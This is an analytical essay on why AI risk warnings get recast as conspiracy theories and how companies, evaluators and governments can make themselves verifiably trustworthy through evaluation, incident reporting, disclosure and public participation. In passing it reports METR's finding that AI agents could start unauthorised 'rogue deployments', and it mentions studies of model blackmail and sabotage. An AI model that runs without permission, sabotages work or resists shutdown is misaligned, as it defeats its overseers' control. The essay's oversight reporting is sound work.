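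Altman's interview with Tucker Carlson in September 2025 shows what can go wrong. Carlson, who has promoted several conspiracy theories, asked about AI and morality, but he also told Altman that someone had murdered a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. San Francisco's medical examiner had ruled the death a suicide, and the police had found no evidence of foul play. Altman said he believed it was suicide. A clip of the exchange spread widely, and Musk, who was in a legal fight with OpenAI, responded on X that the man "was murdered". The interview let Altman answer the accusation in front of people who believed it, but by taking part he also helped spread it to people who had never heard it.

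Even a sympathetic editor can make a clip more sinister than the interview. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the audience at the Berkeley event that one of his videos had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the Anthropic paper the video was about. It then got 10 million views. Everyone who cuts up an interview has the same incentive to make it sound more alarming.

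No study has tested whether a scientist's appearance on a conspiracist programme makes its audience more or less likely to believe in an AI plot. The nearest experiments are by Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, who in 2019 exposed 1,773 people to discussions in which somebody denied established science, mostly about vaccines. The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. A defender who gave the facts or explained the denier's misleading technique reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. However, Schmid and Betsch thought it was better for a scientist to refuse to take part if that would cause the event to be cancelled.

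That is a useful test for AI. There is a reasonable case for a scientist to appear on a programme that will discuss an AI plot anyway, if the host will let them dispute it. Staying away is better if the producers want a scientist to give the subject weight it wouldn't otherwise have. The analogy is loose, though, because Schmid and Betsch's participants heard a full reply rather than 20 seconds selected by someone else.

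A guest can prepare for misleading clips by asking for a live broadcast, or by recording the conversation independently and publishing all of it. Phrasing also matters. If a guest says "AI companies could kill us all, though I don't think they want to", an editor can easily cut the second half. "They could kill us all by accident" is harder to misuse because the danger and its cause are in the same clause.

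## What can institutions do to make warnings harder to recast as a plot?

A good messenger may get people to listen, but listeners still have to judge the companies, governments and campaign groups behind the warning. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks winning their trust is the wrong aim, though most advice on the subject is about how to do it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, she argued that an institution can't produce trust directly, because other people give or withhold it. The institution can only be trustworthy, meaning honest, competent and reliable, and give people evidence of that. Trust in the untrustworthy does harm, as it did to Bernard Madoff's investors. By this standard, an AI company that became more popular without becoming more honest would have made matters worse.

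O'Neill was also puzzled that institutions had spent twenty or thirty years adding audits, targets and reports while polls generally showed trust falling. Part of her explanation is that outsiders can't use much of the information. Hospitals, for instance, give patients consent forms so complicated that a signature mainly protects the hospital. She admits that hardly anyone has studied the decline systematically, and real scandals explain some of it. But her lecture suggests asking of any practice whether it makes the institution behave better and whether someone without expertise can use what it produces.

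### Conspiracy belief in corrupt countries

Conspiracy beliefs are more common in more corrupt countries, as we would expect if untrustworthy institutions encourage them. *There are higher levels of conspiracy beliefs in more corrupt countries* (Alper, 2023) reports four studies, each covering 21 to 25 countries and 4,935 to 24,424 people. All four found this link, and it remained after Alper adjusted for other differences between countries.

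In two of the studies, Alper also found that less educated people believed more conspiracy theories than more educated people did, but only in countries with little corruption. Perhaps educated people in corrupt countries have as much reason for suspicion as everyone else. But the other two studies didn't show this pattern.

These are correlations, and a study of 25 countries has only 25 levels of corruption to compare, however many people take part. Corrupt countries also tend to be poorer, and no adjustment can remove every such difference. Causation could also run the other way, if people who assume that everyone cheats tolerate more bribery. In a very corrupt country, someone who suspects officials of secret deals may also be right. The studies make it more plausible that honest institutions reduce conspiracy belief, but they don't show how much an AI company would gain by publishing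 its test results.

### Evidence and outside evaluation

An institution that publishes the evidence behind a warning or a reassurance, and not just the conclusion, lets other people find its mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, the testing organisation that critics attacked in September, reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence was inadequate (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

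Few members of the public will read such a report, so it can fail O'Neill's second test, as consent forms do. A one-page summary that links each claim to its evidence would help. A single safety score would be even easier to read, but O'Neill warns that simple rankings hide doubtful assumptions. School league tables, for example, treat exam marks in every subject as equivalent.

Outside evaluators can examine AI models that the public can't access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to veto the report, an improvement on some earlier agreements.

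The companies did have other ways to influence METR's work. Any of them could have dropped out partway through without the public knowing, and METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor very relevant. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and as one reader commented, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. A law could change that by requiring companies to admit evaluators chosen by someone else and to contribute to a shared fund that pays the evaluators.

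### Reporting accidents quickly

When outsiders discover an accident before the responsible institution announces it, the delay looks like a cover-up. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout two days later. This gave people good reason to doubt the government's later statements.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Early reports often contain errors, so developers should state what investigators don't know yet and when the next update will come. Outsiders can then check the company's account. For example, METR published its own brief investigation of how the AI agents behaved in the attack on Hugging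 Face.

Reporting rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. METR acknowledges this in a proposal on what developers should disclose, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. AI regulators could partly address this by treating a company that reports its own accident more leniently than one that hides it. In a similar arrangement, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA have usually avoided a penalty for it since the 1970s. Frequent reports might still alarm people, or those who suspect a hoax might see them as a campaign to frighten the public. Including minor and harmless cases would at least make it harder to accuse anyone of reporting only the scariest ones.

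### Funders and whistleblowers

When an organisation names its funders, critics cannot claim to have uncovered them. METR disclosed that it took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment of the company, but did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Readers can then judge whether that is a serious conflict of interest.

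Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, however. In 2001 the energy company Enron disclosed that it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the previous year's audit and $27 million for other work. Investors could see that Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron, but they still lost nearly everything when the company collapsed that December. A safety group that wants to be independent could limit how much of its budget comes from any one donor.

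If institutions protect whistleblowers and still no insider describes a plot, that silence is stronger evidence that there isn't one. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, former employees' silence proved little because speaking out was risky.

SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers. The protection mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, but an engineer in another department may notice a danger first. Legal protection also can't make up for losing friends or a career. A protected whistleblower can still be wrong, so it helps to have an independent office that can read the documents confidentially and publish its findings.

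### A public record of forecasts and mistakes

People who warn about the future will sometimes be wrong, and opponents will remember it. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported without a proper scientific basis that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. When an Indian government study disputed claims of rapid melting in 2009, the panel's chairman called the study "voodoo science". The panel admitted the error in January 2010 and later adopted a formal procedure for correcting its reports. The mistake was one passage in a report of many hundreds of pages, but the chairman's scorn made it look like dishonesty.

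An AI company or safety group could keep a public list of its forecasts, with the date, the probability and what would count as a miss. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of AI agents would be a good first entry. The list would have to include every forecast, because listing only the successes would just promote the organization. The list should also keep old versions of its entries, as METR did with its review when Anthropic planned changes to its February report. METR published both the original review and an updated one.

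Critics will use the failed predictions in an open record of forecasts, but everyone else can compare them with the correct ones. The record also makes a forecaster less likely to reinterpret a failed prediction as a success.

### Giving the public a say

People who take part in a decision have less reason to think that others made it secretly. Richards notes that protesters in Utah complained that officials had pushed the Stratos data center through without adequate consultation. O'Leary's story about Chinese money then shifted attention from that complaint to who the protesters were.

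A consultation held after officials have decided is worse than useless, because residents will correctly conclude that it was a show. In a better one, officials would publish the expected water use, electricity demand and tax breaks before the vote, name the company that will use the building, and leave the council free to refuse. Some places have gone further and let residents vote. Alhambra, California put a data center ban on its November 2026 ballot, and Ohio's Supreme Court ordered a special election on one in Trenton, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Voters can make bad decisions too, and a local vote on a data center won't settle whether anyone should train superintelligence.

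Citizens' assemblies are better suited to national questions. Organisers choose ordinary people at random, let them question experts over several weekends and ask for recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and the following year 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. Randomly chosen citizens are hard to portray as a hidden elite, but critics can still accuse the organisers of picking biased experts. An assembly on AI should therefore hear from people who think talk of extinction is a distraction as well as people who fear extinction.

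Governments can also waste a citizens' assembly by failing to act on its proposals. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly of 150 citizens "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. The members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. A government that isn't willing to act on an assembly's proposals should say so before convening it.

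### Evidence that has to stay secret

Openness is harder when publishing the evidence could do damage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

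Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since helping competitors go faster would worsen the race that Amodei had warned about. But the same information is also worth money to Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell which consideration mattered more.

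These redactions are tolerable because METR had seen the evidence and could publish its main conclusions. METR also had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it wouldn't necessarily have ended the argument.

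An earlier report by Anthropic is harder to defend. In August the company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

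METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and the difference between that and 2 hardly matters. But while confidentiality can justify leaving out data, it can't justify leaving out uncertainty. Anthropic could have said that it might already be past 2 without telling competitors anything useful.

#### The White House framework

The US government has been far more secretive. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government had met its 1 August 2026 deadline for finishing a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before release, but wouldn't say what was in it or who had seen it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish it, according to *Left-right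 coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would release nothing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the list of withheld material, there are 30 records totalling 60 pages: the seven-page framework itself, a draft executive order that the government cites as covering the legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government's grounds included confidential business information and "grave damage to national security". In March, the same office had proposed rules affirming its commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure" (Office of the National Cyber Director, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*, 2026).

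Some of this secrecy may be justified. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful model could help hackers choose targets. It is much harder to see why the government can't publish anything about who decides, how long a review takes or how a company can appeal, since public laws contain that sort of information.

| | Anthropic's redactions in November | The White House framework |
|---|---|---|
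| What is missing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | All 30 records, including the framework |
| Main reason given | It could help other developers go faster | National security and confidential business information |
| What the public gets | METR's conclusions and a table describing the gaps | A list of the records with dates and legal grounds |
| Independent check | METR read the evidence | None announced by early November |

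People are already suspicious about what the government has withheld. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, points out for Protect Democracy that this administration has a history of using regulation to reward some companies and punish others. A TechRadar headline by Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, said the framework might be hiding corruption. Nobody has published evidence of that. But someone checking for favouritism would need the names of the trusted partners, and the government has withheld all of them. A judge in a freedom of information case can read disputed records privately, which allows an independent check without publication.

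Government testing of AI may be getting more secretive. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked about reports that the federal centre that tests AI models had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

#### How to withhold something honestly

Withholding is easiest to defend when publication would cause a specific harm, such as showing attackers how to get past a company's security, and when the institution withholds no more than it has to. Embarrassment and a falling share price aren't good enough reasons. The case is less clear for trade secrets whose release might also speed up a dangerous race, so an outsider should judge the redactions as well as the evidence. METR (2026) did this in March when it reviewed a report on whether an Anthropic model might sabotage the company's work, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated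 R&D" section* didn't judge whether Anthropic should have left out the non-public evidence.

An honest notice might read like this invented one:

> We have left out the results of four tests because they describe a way to get past our security. An outside evaluator, whom we don't pay, has read them and agrees that publishing them would help attackers. The evaluator also thinks the results make the danger look somewhat greater than our summary does. We will publish the results once we have fixed the weakness, or explain by 1 June why we haven't.

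The sentence about the disagreement is the most valuable part, because a company that used its evaluator only for appearances would have left it out.

Some people will decide that the evaluator is in on the plot. Evaluators also have to keep secrets, which can look sinister. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers refer to unreleased models by codename. This is ordinary caution with a company's secrets, but a screenshot of a codename could look like proof of a conspiracy. METR sensibly published a description of the system before anyone could expose it.

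### Scenarios that people might mistake for plans

Governments and researchers need to rehearse AI disasters. Openness didn't stop conspiracy theorists from using Event 201, but keeping an exercise secret is worse. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, but it didn't publish the findings, which showed that the country wasn't ready. The Guardian published a leaked copy of the report in May 2020, after Covid-19 arrived, and the government released it that October. People who said officials had hidden something were right, although it was evidence of poor preparation, not a plan to cause a pandemic.

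Publication can also lead people to ask why officials prepared badly for a disaster, which is a much better question than whether they caused it. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed for a fictional hurricane, named Pam, striking New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and congressional investigators used the exercise to ask why officials who had foreseen so much had prepared so badly.

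No experiment has tested how to label a scenario, but the way conspiracy theorists have used old ones suggests some precautions:

- Put "fictional exercise" and the date on every page and every frame of video, because people will share a screenshot without its context. Invented news broadcasts are especially risky.
- Publish the funders, the participants and a list of earlier exercises, so that one held shortly before a real disaster doesn't look unique.
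- Write several endings, including one in which nothing terrible happens. A plan has only one intended outcome.
- Leave out real companies and people where possible. An exercise in which "OpenAI" loses control of a model in March will look like inside knowledge if something similar happens in April.
- Keep the exercise separate from any campaign for new laws, and publish what the players got wrong.

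A vague scenario with an imaginary company teaches the players less about how real companies would behave, so organisers may sometimes decide that realism is worth the risk. They should then explain why they chose the realistic details.

### Regulation that isn't a bid for control

Some people will call any AI safety law a bid for control. No clause will persuade those who see a regulator as a servant of the Antichrist. But many others have a reasonable worry, because governments do keep and expand emergency powers, and large companies do try to capture their regulators. Supporters of a law can answer this worry only by changing what the law allows. One test is whether supporters would still accept the law if the politician they trust least were enforcing it.

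A law can let an agency test the most capable models and delay a dangerous release, while forbidding it to read users' conversations or decide what a model may say about politics. People who fear censorship can check these limits in the text of the law. However, a narrow law may not cover a danger nobody has thought of yet, in which case legislators would have to amend it.

Lawmakers can answer the complaint that safety rules protect big companies from start-ups by applying the rules only above a certain level of capability or computing power, and by making them stricter for richer companies. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a small company could also build something dangerous, particularly as training becomes cheaper. Free government testing would let lawmakers apply the rules to small companies without bankrupting them.

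**Court review.** If the government stops a company from releasing a model, the company should be able to make the government prove its case to a judge, who publishes reasons. Courts are slow, and a dangerous model could spread in the meantime. A short emergency delay that lapses unless a judge extends it is a reasonable compromise.

If a power has an expiry date, say after three years, its supporters have to show that the country still needs it, but this protects people less than it seems to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law that let investigators demand business records until the end of 2005, then kept renewing that power until 2020. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency used it to collect records of a large share of Americans' phone calls, with the approval of a court that met in secret. Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals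 court ruled that the law had never authorised it.

That programme had an expiry date and oversight by judges, but the public didn't know how the government was interpreting the law, so voters couldn't object when Congress renewed it. The White House's AI framework has the same weakness. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. Because the text is secret, outsiders can't check whether it has limited powers, an appeal, an expiry date or any protection for smaller companies. The president calls the danger of AI a hoax, but his administration has given people who fear a secret bid for control a better example than any safety campaigner has.
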